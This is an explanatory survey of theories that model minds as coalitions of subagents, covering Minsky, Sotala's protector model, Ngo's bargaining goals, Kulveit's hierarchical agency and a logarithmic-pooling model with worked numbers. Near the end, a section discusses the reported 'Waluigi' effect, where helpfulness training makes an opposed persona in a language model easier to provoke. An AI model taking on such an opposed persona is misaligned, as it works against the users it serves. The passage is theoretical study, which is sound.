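A change in the environment can also favour separate parts when the agent does notice it but has little time to react. *Compromising with Compulsion*, a self-described highly speculative essay, illustrates this with a game. A player sees a row of pictures, either all rabbits except one duck or all ducks except one rabbit, and has to point to the odd one out. Some of the pictures could be either animal. With plenty of time, the player can compare each picture with both animals. If time is short and a coloured light shows which animal is in the majority, checking each picture against that animal alone is faster.

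The player may then classify the same ambiguous picture as a rabbit under one light and as a duck under the other. Each classification routine takes over when its light comes on, and the two serve the same purpose and never run at the same time. An observer could describe them as two subagents with contradictory beliefs, but they would conflict only if both lights were on, or if one routine kept running after its light had gone out.

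*Selection processes for subagents* argues that late information and time pressure can favour separate optimisers, and suggests that changing demands could too. If an animal always needs food but only occasionally has to hide from predators, adding a separate system for hiding may be easier for evolution than rebuilding the one for finding food. Keeping the systems separate also means that a mutation in one leaves the other intact, which is close to Bisin and Iantchev's argument. The two systems could share one model of the world while ranking outcomes differently.

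The essay proposes an experiment to test the idea about late information. A researcher would train a neural network on a game and give it almost all the relevant facts at the start. The network would have to store its conclusions in its second-to-last layer. Only the last layer would receive one more random fact, which determines the best policy. If the idea is right, the earlier layers should develop separate modules that each prepare a policy, and the last layer should switch between them.

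A positive result would show that the network prepares several plans, but not that it contains subagents. A chess player can prepare a reply to each of two possible moves without containing two players. To test whether the modules search for good actions by their own standards, the researcher could change what counts as success for one of them and see whether it finds a new way to succeed. The essay concedes that deliberately withholding the crucial fact until the last moment makes the test somewhat artificial. It also treats as unsettled whether the human brain contains subagents at all.

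A reply to the essay suggests a second test, in which the researcher can adjust how easily a task divides. A network receives two groups of numbers and has to estimate the median of the combined set. If the groups are far apart, one part of the network can find the largest number in the lower group while another finds the smallest in the upper group, and the median is halfway between the two. As the groups move closer together, the network has to make more comparisons across them, and separate parts become less useful. As with the berries and the pond, distance affects how independently the parts can work, but here it makes them easier to separate without creating conflict between them.

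Another reply is that an agent may not need separate parts to be in conflict. A future situation is too complicated to hold in mind at once, so people form preferences by attending to one aspect of it at a time. A party may appeal to someone when she thinks of her friends but not when she thinks of the journey home. A phone call from a friend or the sound of rain could then change what she wants to do, even if the same process produces both preferences.

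## Models of the mind as many negotiating agents

Dulberg and colleagues' modules each had their own reward, but they could not bargain with one another, form alliances or shut one another out. Several writers have proposed models of the mind whose parts can do some of these things.

### A society of simple processes

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, presented the best-known of these models in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He tries to explain how intelligence can come from combining parts that have none into societies. In the prologue, he calls these parts "agents" and describes each as "mindless by itself" (quoted in Durusau, 2013). Minsky's agents need not have preferences, so many would not count as subagents, though the larger groups he calls agencies come closer.

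Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) quotes Minsky's account of trying to work on a problem while bored and sleepy. Minsky imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working for a while, although Challenger had never cared about such problems. Minsky thinks his agency for work used anger to hold off sleep. It could not just switch sleep off, because animals whose parts could switch off sleep, hunger or pain would soon die. Evolution must therefore have removed the direct connections, leaving only indirect methods such as fantasies and promises of reward.

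Minsky also suggested how a deadlock might end. According to his Principle of Non-Compromise, which the *Glossary of Terms* takes from the book, the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes against its own competitors. For example, if an animal's feeding processes cannot settle on one of two bushes, the drive to feed weakens and the animal may go to sleep instead, without any process having to compare the bushes.

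### Fears and protectors

Sotala's essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind* gives a more detailed account. It divides the brain into subsystems that communicate partly through a "global workspace", whose contents are conscious and available to many brain systems at once. One essay, *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, introduces the idea through the design of a robot that has to learn by trial and error without destroying itself.

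The robot keeps a separate memory of situations that came just before serious damage. It uses this memory to train a fear model, which estimates how likely the present situation is to end in catastrophe. Because the fear model reacts only when danger is already close, the robot also has "managers", which learn what tends to set off the fear model and block actions that lead there. If the fear model reacts anyway, "firefighters" try to end the reaction. A default planner looks for the most rewarding action.

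These subagents act by voting for what enters the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to cook breakfast. At each step, the robot picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its votes. An intention leads to movement only if it stays in the workspace for several steps, so blocking an action is easier than carrying it out. Suppose an intention has to win three draws in a row. If the planner casts two votes for breakfast and a manager casts six for something else, breakfast wins all three draws with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If other subagents add four votes for breakfast, it has half the votes but wins all three draws with a probability of only 1 in 8.

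The subagents can form alliances even though they cannot observe one another. For example, a manager subagent that guards against burns may learn that voting for the planner's intention to cook dinner blocks a curious subagent's intention to poke the stove.

Managers and firefighters can also go wrong, because they respond to the alarm rather than the danger. A firefighter can end the fear of the stove by filling the workspace with engrossing pictures. The robot then gets no breakfast. This may set off a second fear, of never achieving anything, which pushes the robot back towards the stove. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem, which arises when an agent delegates part of its purpose to a subsystem with a narrower goal.

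*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* applies the model to people through the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with others was unsafe. He developed a protector (a manager or firefighter) that made him agree to whatever people asked. As an adult he agrees to so much that he has no time for himself, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that is not enough, a third causes exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse. Each later protector deals with harm that earlier ones failed to prevent or helped cause.

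The first protector suited the home in which it formed. Sotala expects such arrangements to work tolerably for most people, but to break down when their surroundings change or become so stressful that almost anything sets off a protector. One protector may then set off another until no room is left for planning. Dasgupta and Maskin also attribute conflict to preferences that have outlasted the conditions that produced them, but in their theory those preferences formed over evolutionary time rather than within one person's life.

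Sotala defines akrasia as disagreement among subagents about what to do. In Davidson's account, the man on the tram has already weighed his reasons and then acts against the result, whereas in Sotala's model the judgement that going back is a waste of time may belong only to the planner, one voter among several. A person changes a habit when the system as a whole thinks the new behaviour sufficiently likely to be better, no powerful protector objects, and the person has enough slack to try it.

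This explanation can account for any failure to change, since one can always say that some subagent remained unconvinced. It therefore needs independent evidence of the subagent, as do the models of choice that can fit any behaviour by adding selves.

### Neuroscience and therapeutic practice

Some of that evidence comes from neuroscience. When brain systems send conflicting commands to the muscles, only one can take effect at a time, and neuroscientists think the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select it. In a model by Peter Redgrave and others, different systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. Signals returning from the basal ganglia suppress the weaker bidders until one action dominates. For instance, someone's hunger might suppress a mild worry throughout dinner, until smoke fills the room and the bid to run away wins.

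Redgrave and colleagues also distinguish goal-directed control, which compares predicted outcomes, from habitual control, in which a cue triggers a learned response. Habits tend to take over after long practice and under stress. Chronically stressed rats, for example, become insensitive to changes in the value of the outcomes of their actions. This fits Sotala's claim that stress makes behaviour more rigid. But it is evidence of competing control systems, and a habit that persists regardless of the value of its outcome is a poor candidate for a subagent with preferences.

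The fear model and the managers come from machine learning, where researchers had proposed similar devices for keeping artificial learners out of danger.

The idea of protectors comes from Internal Family Systems, Richard Schwartz's form of psychotherapy. It holds that painful experiences create "exiles", parts that carry the memories, and that managers and firefighters keep these exiles out of awareness. Clients talk to their parts and try to persuade the protectors that the old danger has passed. The therapy also holds that everyone has a calm and curious "Self" beneath the parts. Sotala reinterprets this Self as the state in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. The link between these parts and the bidders in the basal ganglia is Sotala's own hypothesis.

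Sotala presents the robot only as a reason to think that something like the therapeutic model could be true, and acknowledges that there is very little peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy. Matuschak, in *Internal family systems*, lists a 2017 pilot study by Shelley Haddock and colleagues, which compared the therapy with cognitive behavioural therapy in 37 female students. Depressive symptoms declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Even clear evidence that talking to one's parts helps would not show that the parts exist, because talking to imaginary parts might help too.

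Readers of Sotala's essay raised this possibility. One suggested that the mind creates subpersonalities when someone asks about them, as an actor improvises a character. Another argued that the therapy works on learned models of the world, such as "a serious project must be stressful", which output predictions but have no goals. The first objection does not apply to Sotala's subagents, because they are simple learners and not miniature people. One could test the second by blocking a supposed protector's usual method. If Eric can no longer avoid people and the same part finds another way to keep requests from reaching him, it behaves like something with a preference. A fixed expectation that refusing is dangerous would not by itself produce the new method.

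### Goals that bargain

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a theory in which subagents understand their situation and bargain with each other. His *Coalitional agency* begins with what happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change. For example, a medieval believer wants above all to get his soul into heaven, but later concludes that there are no souls. He can drop the goal or look for a reasonable substitute, such as avoiding torture while alive. Agents therefore must revise their goals as they learn, although they also have reason to preserve them.

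Ngo suggests treating each goal as a subagent that pursues its own interests. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which bargains with the others. External incentives affect the strength of each goal's bargaining position. On this view, an unsophisticated goal can keep its influence after more sophisticated ones arrive if it secured that influence early enough.

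Ngo acknowledges that the first assumption becomes less plausible for simpler subagents, and that something would have to make internal agreements binding. One suggestion is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can expect its future self to break the ones it makes now, so all these selves benefit from mutual trust. This resembles Ainslie's bargain among successive selves and has the same weakness, since a later self cannot punish an earlier one. Another risk is a kind of organisational decay, in which every subagent has a say in every decision and clear areas of responsibility disappear.

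*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a follow-up that Ngo supervised, considers when such goals come into conflict. In its example, Bob sees himself as a vegan and a good family member. The first goal affects his shopping, the second matters when he visits home, and they rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever goal loses may persist as guilt, leading him to donate to an animal charity or be especially grateful to his relatives. The essay describes this as a struggle for power between the goals. However, a single agent that values both would also try to make up for whichever it had neglected, so guilt alone does not show that there are two subagents.

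### Markets, auctions and votes

In 2025 Ngo proposed a more specific version, in which a subagent is a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. The number of subagents depends on how consistent a cluster must be. Under a strict standard, subagents are small clusters, such as someone's beliefs and desires about one object, while under a loose standard they are whole ideologies.

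The simplest way to combine such clusters is to average their recommendations, giving more weight to the confident ones, but this rewards a subagent for exaggerating. Ngo therefore looks for procedures in which each subagent does best by being honest, and proposes a different one for each kind of disagreement.

He suggests a market for predictions. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.5. A subagent that thinks rain is 70 per cent likely expects to gain 0.2 by buying one. Subagents that predict well grow richer and so have more influence on later prices.

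Choosing actions requires a different mechanism, because a plan usually succeeds only if one subagent can control every step. Ngo suggests an auction in which the winner pays its bid, carries out its plan and receives the reward. This discourages subagents from overstating the value of their plans, since one that bids 15 for a plan that brings in 10 loses 5.

Values are harder, since no later observation reveals which values were right. Here Ngo favours a random ballot, which picks one subagent's favourite option with probability equal to its share of the votes. Because this rule involves chance, Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. The random ballot also encourages compromise. Suppose one subagent has 60 per cent of the votes and wants to work all day, and another has 40 per cent and wants to rest all day. Each values its own favourite at 10, the other's at 0, and half a day of each at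 8. If both vote for their favourites, they get 6 and 4 on average. If they agree to vote for the compromise, each gets 8. However, a subagent can start by demanding something extreme to win larger concessions.

Ngo's central hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions together would often settle on a procedure like this. They would bargain over procedures because they cannot foresee every decision. Ngo finds some support in Critch's result that an efficient machine gives more weight to whoever's beliefs have better predicted its observations, much as a prediction market does. But that result covers only differences in belief, so it gives no reason to expect auctions for actions or random ballots for values. Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative.

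### Wholes and parts of the same kind

A market combined with an auction and a ballot is not obviously an agent. Ngo suggests calling the market's prices the combined system's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a theory that doesn't need this translation because the whole and its parts are the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent.

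Kulveit also requires that the objects represent something like intentions, and that the theory be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels. A company may have different beliefs from its employees, want them to be more loyal, or gain power at their expense. Similarly, some people run what Kulveit calls an "internal dictatorship", suppressing many of their motives, while others try to make their desires trust the whole. Kulveit compares current knowledge to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of the subject but nobody had a common mathematics for it.

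Such a theory would also have to distinguish groups that are agents from groups that are not. Kulveit's working test is whether treating a group as having beliefs and desires helps predict what it does. An ant colony passes this test more easily than a crowd in a shopping centre.

A reviewer of the essay proposes a stricter test, under which a decision is intentional only if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss a coin. Each may have chosen sensibly, for instance because each believed the other would anticipate a definite choice. But together they have produced a lottery over four equally likely outcomes, and no expected utility maximiser strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. The pair therefore fails the test and is not an agent, even though each player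 can be one.

### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) meet Kulveit's first requirement by treating every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to make those predictions come true. For example, an agent that likes cats gives high probability to stroking one.

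To combine several agents, Lee and colleagues use logarithmic pooling. If agent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined agent gives that outcome the probability

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another distribution, so it can itself be a member of a larger group. An agent's utility for an outcome is its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Pooling therefore adds up the members' utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and then turns the sum back into probabilities.

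Lee and colleagues next ask whether members benefit from joining. A member benefits if its expected log score is higher when outcomes follow the pool's distribution than when they follow its own. Here are two pairs of agents with equal weights and three possible outcomes:

| | First pair | Second pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One member | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 |
| Other member | 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
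| Pool | 0.9375, 0.03125, 0.03125 | 0.625, 0.1875, 0.1875 |
| Each member's expected log score alone | −0.358 | −0.856 |
| Each member's expected log score in the pool | −0.318 | −1.145 |

In the first pair, the members share a strong favourite and disagree only about unlikely alternatives. Each alternative has one member strongly against it, so pooling makes the alternatives less likely overall and the favourite more likely. Both members gain 0.040. In the second pair, the favourite also becomes more likely, but the probability of each member's least favoured outcome rises from 0.05 to nearly 0.19, and both members lose.

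The difference follows from a general formula. A member's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution (a measure of how spread out it is), minus the entropy of the pool, minus a measure of how far the pool diverges from the member. For the first pair, the gain is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041 = 0.040. In the second pair, the pool is more spread out than its members, so they lose even before the divergence is subtracted.

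Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can never form a pool in which one gains and neither loses. The pool's probability for each outcome lies between theirs. If one agent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79. The second agent gains about 0.08, but the first loses 0.25 because the outcome it favours has become less likely. Both agents lose if they favour different outcomes.

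Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, also cannot benefit every member, however many outcomes there are, because averaging different distributions always produces one that is more spread out than they are on average. For the first pair, it gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and each member's expected score falls to −0.445. Linear pooling amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide. Ngo's random ballot works in much the same way, which suggests that its benefits must come from the deals subagents make before they vote.

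With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member of a group of any size, but for some groups no choice of weights achieves this. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a demanding job may help someone's career but hurt the part of them that wants sleep. Kulveit wanted a theory to describe this kind of conflict between levels, although the model gives the losing subagent no way to object.

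Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents that, when pooled, give back the original agent. Like the theorem about veto committees, this result shows that the agent can be described in terms of subagents but leaves open whether it contains them.

### Whether a log score is a preference

Lee and colleagues choose the log score because neural networks such as language models are trained to maximise the log probability of their data. But training rewards a network for matching the outcomes that occur, while the welfare test keeps each member's probabilities fixed and compares how well different outcomes would suit that member. A forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.9 would score best in a town where it rained every day, but she may not want rain. Treating the log score as welfare is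 more natural for an agent that produces the outcomes itself, as a language model does when it generates the next word.

Even then, an agent that samples from its own distribution does not maximise its own log score. In the first pair, either member would score −0.105 if the first outcome were certain, which is better than it does alone or in the pool. In the second pair, both members agree about which outcome is best, and each would score −0.693 if that outcome were certain, compared with −0.856 alone. Both would therefore gain from an agreement always to choose it. They lose because of how the pool combines their probabilities, not because their ends are incompatible.

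A log score also contains more information than a preference. Doubling all of an agent's utilities does not change the behaviour of an expected utility maximiser. But if an agent gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, doubling its log scores produces a different agent, with probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. The scale of the scores represents how consistently the agent pursues what it favours. Log scores therefore give the subagents a common unit, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply, but the unit comes from the definition of the scores, not from measuring how strongly each subagent wants something.

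### Opposed personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply the model to an effect that users have reported, in which training a language model to be helpful makes it easier to provoke the opposite behaviour. The helpful persona is nicknamed "Luigi" and its opposite "Waluigi", after two video-game characters. Suppose training increases the weight of the helpful component but keeps the language model's overall distribution almost unchanged. If no other component that favours helpfulness loses weight, some opposed component must gain weight to cancel the change.

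The conclusion follows fairly directly from these assumptions. Training for helpfulness usually aims to change behaviour noticeably. A second theorem states that, when the total change must stay small, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful persona alone. Lee and colleagues caution that the personas are components of a mathematical model and may not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

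### Whether human parts plan against each other

Critics with a background in computational neuroscience doubt that people have subagents of the kind Ngo describes. They accept that drives compete in parallel, but planning several steps ahead uses the global workspace, which they believe can serve only one goal at a time. On this view, a person is one planner that pursues different goals in turn. If someone seems to be scheming against himself, the whole person did the scheming earlier, while pursuing a different goal.

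Defenders of subagents answer with cases of self-deception. One man who was trying to save money felt tempted to buy a pizza quickly, before he could notice what it would cost. That looks like one part of him trying to keep another part uninformed. Status-seeking, which people are often barely aware of, seems to involve similar self-deception.

The critics reply that simple learning can produce these tricks. Someone who has often felt better after closing a website before reading hostile comments will learn to close it, without any part having planned to avoid them. The man with the pizza may likewise have learned that quick purchases feel better than slow ones. It would count against this explanation if a part prevented an unfamiliar threat by a new method with several steps while the person was thinking of something else, but none of these examples shows that.

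This objection is much weaker against Sotala's model, whose managers learn by experience which votes keep an alarm quiet, than against Ngo's assumption that goals understand their own situation. Parts that take turns can also conflict seriously, as Ainslie's successive selves do.

### Whether the coalition would last

Even if subagents can bargain, one of them may end up in charge. A person who wakes with a hangover has one motive to enjoy parties and another to be productive. The productive motive has a reason to prevent the next party, while the party motive cares only about the present and has no reason to defend itself the morning after. A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* argues that the far-sighted motive should therefore win over time, but that it often doesn't because friends and advertising keep reviving the party motive. People may also come to see parties as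 part of who they are, which makes the party motive care about the future too.

The subagents could also come under one member's rule by picking a leader at random, and together they would then become an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo answers that this is very inefficient. Critch and Russell's Alice and Bob, for example, would do better on average by sharing the cake than by letting a random leader take all of it. But a merged agent with suitable weights would also share the cake, so the best reason to remain a coalition is still that the members cannot foresee the decisions they will face.

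Critics add that close cooperation tends to turn subagents into components. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, some of which catch prey while others keep the colony afloat. They depend on one another so completely that most people mistake the colony for a single jellyfish. A coalition that works this well behaves like one agent, and describing its members as negotiators no longer helps to predict what it does. Ngo compares internal dictatorship with political dictatorship. Countries may fall into dictatorship, he argues, but it leaves them weaker than their rivals. It is unclear whether the comparison holds for minds, because the parts of a mind cannot move to a better mind the way citizens can move to a better country.

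### Whether robust agents need subagents

The most direct objection is that some capable agents have no subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by one fixed rule. A program that approximates AIXI learned to play a range of simple games from scratch, with one set of beliefs and one reward. Also, if every agent had to consist of smaller agents, each of those would need subagents of its own, and the division would never end.

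Ngo replies to the last point that the series of subagents ends with agents whose tasks are so simple that planning and habit hardly differ. An agent for picking up a cup might assign a value of 1 to succeeding within the next second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking the cup over. He also accepts that an agent with enough foresight does not need a coalition. For example, Stockfish, a leading chess program, can make moves that violate ordinary chess principles because it has calculated so many of the consequences.

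But no agent can calculate like that about the world in general, and Ngo argues that an agent without this ability should keep several partly incompatible ways of understanding its situation. One subagent may produce a clever plan that another cannot criticise in the plan's own terms, even though the second has learned from experience that such plans fail. An agent that forced everything into a single set of concepts might lose that warning. Ngo adds that standard models of expected utility maximisers do not explain how an agent acquires new concepts.

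Critics reply that an agent can keep incompatible models without making them compete for power. It could consult each model and decide for itself, or work out what a coalition would recommend and do that. This reply seems right about goals. Ngo's argument gives a good reason for an agent to contain parts with different beliefs, which may recommend different actions, but it does not show that those parts need different goals.
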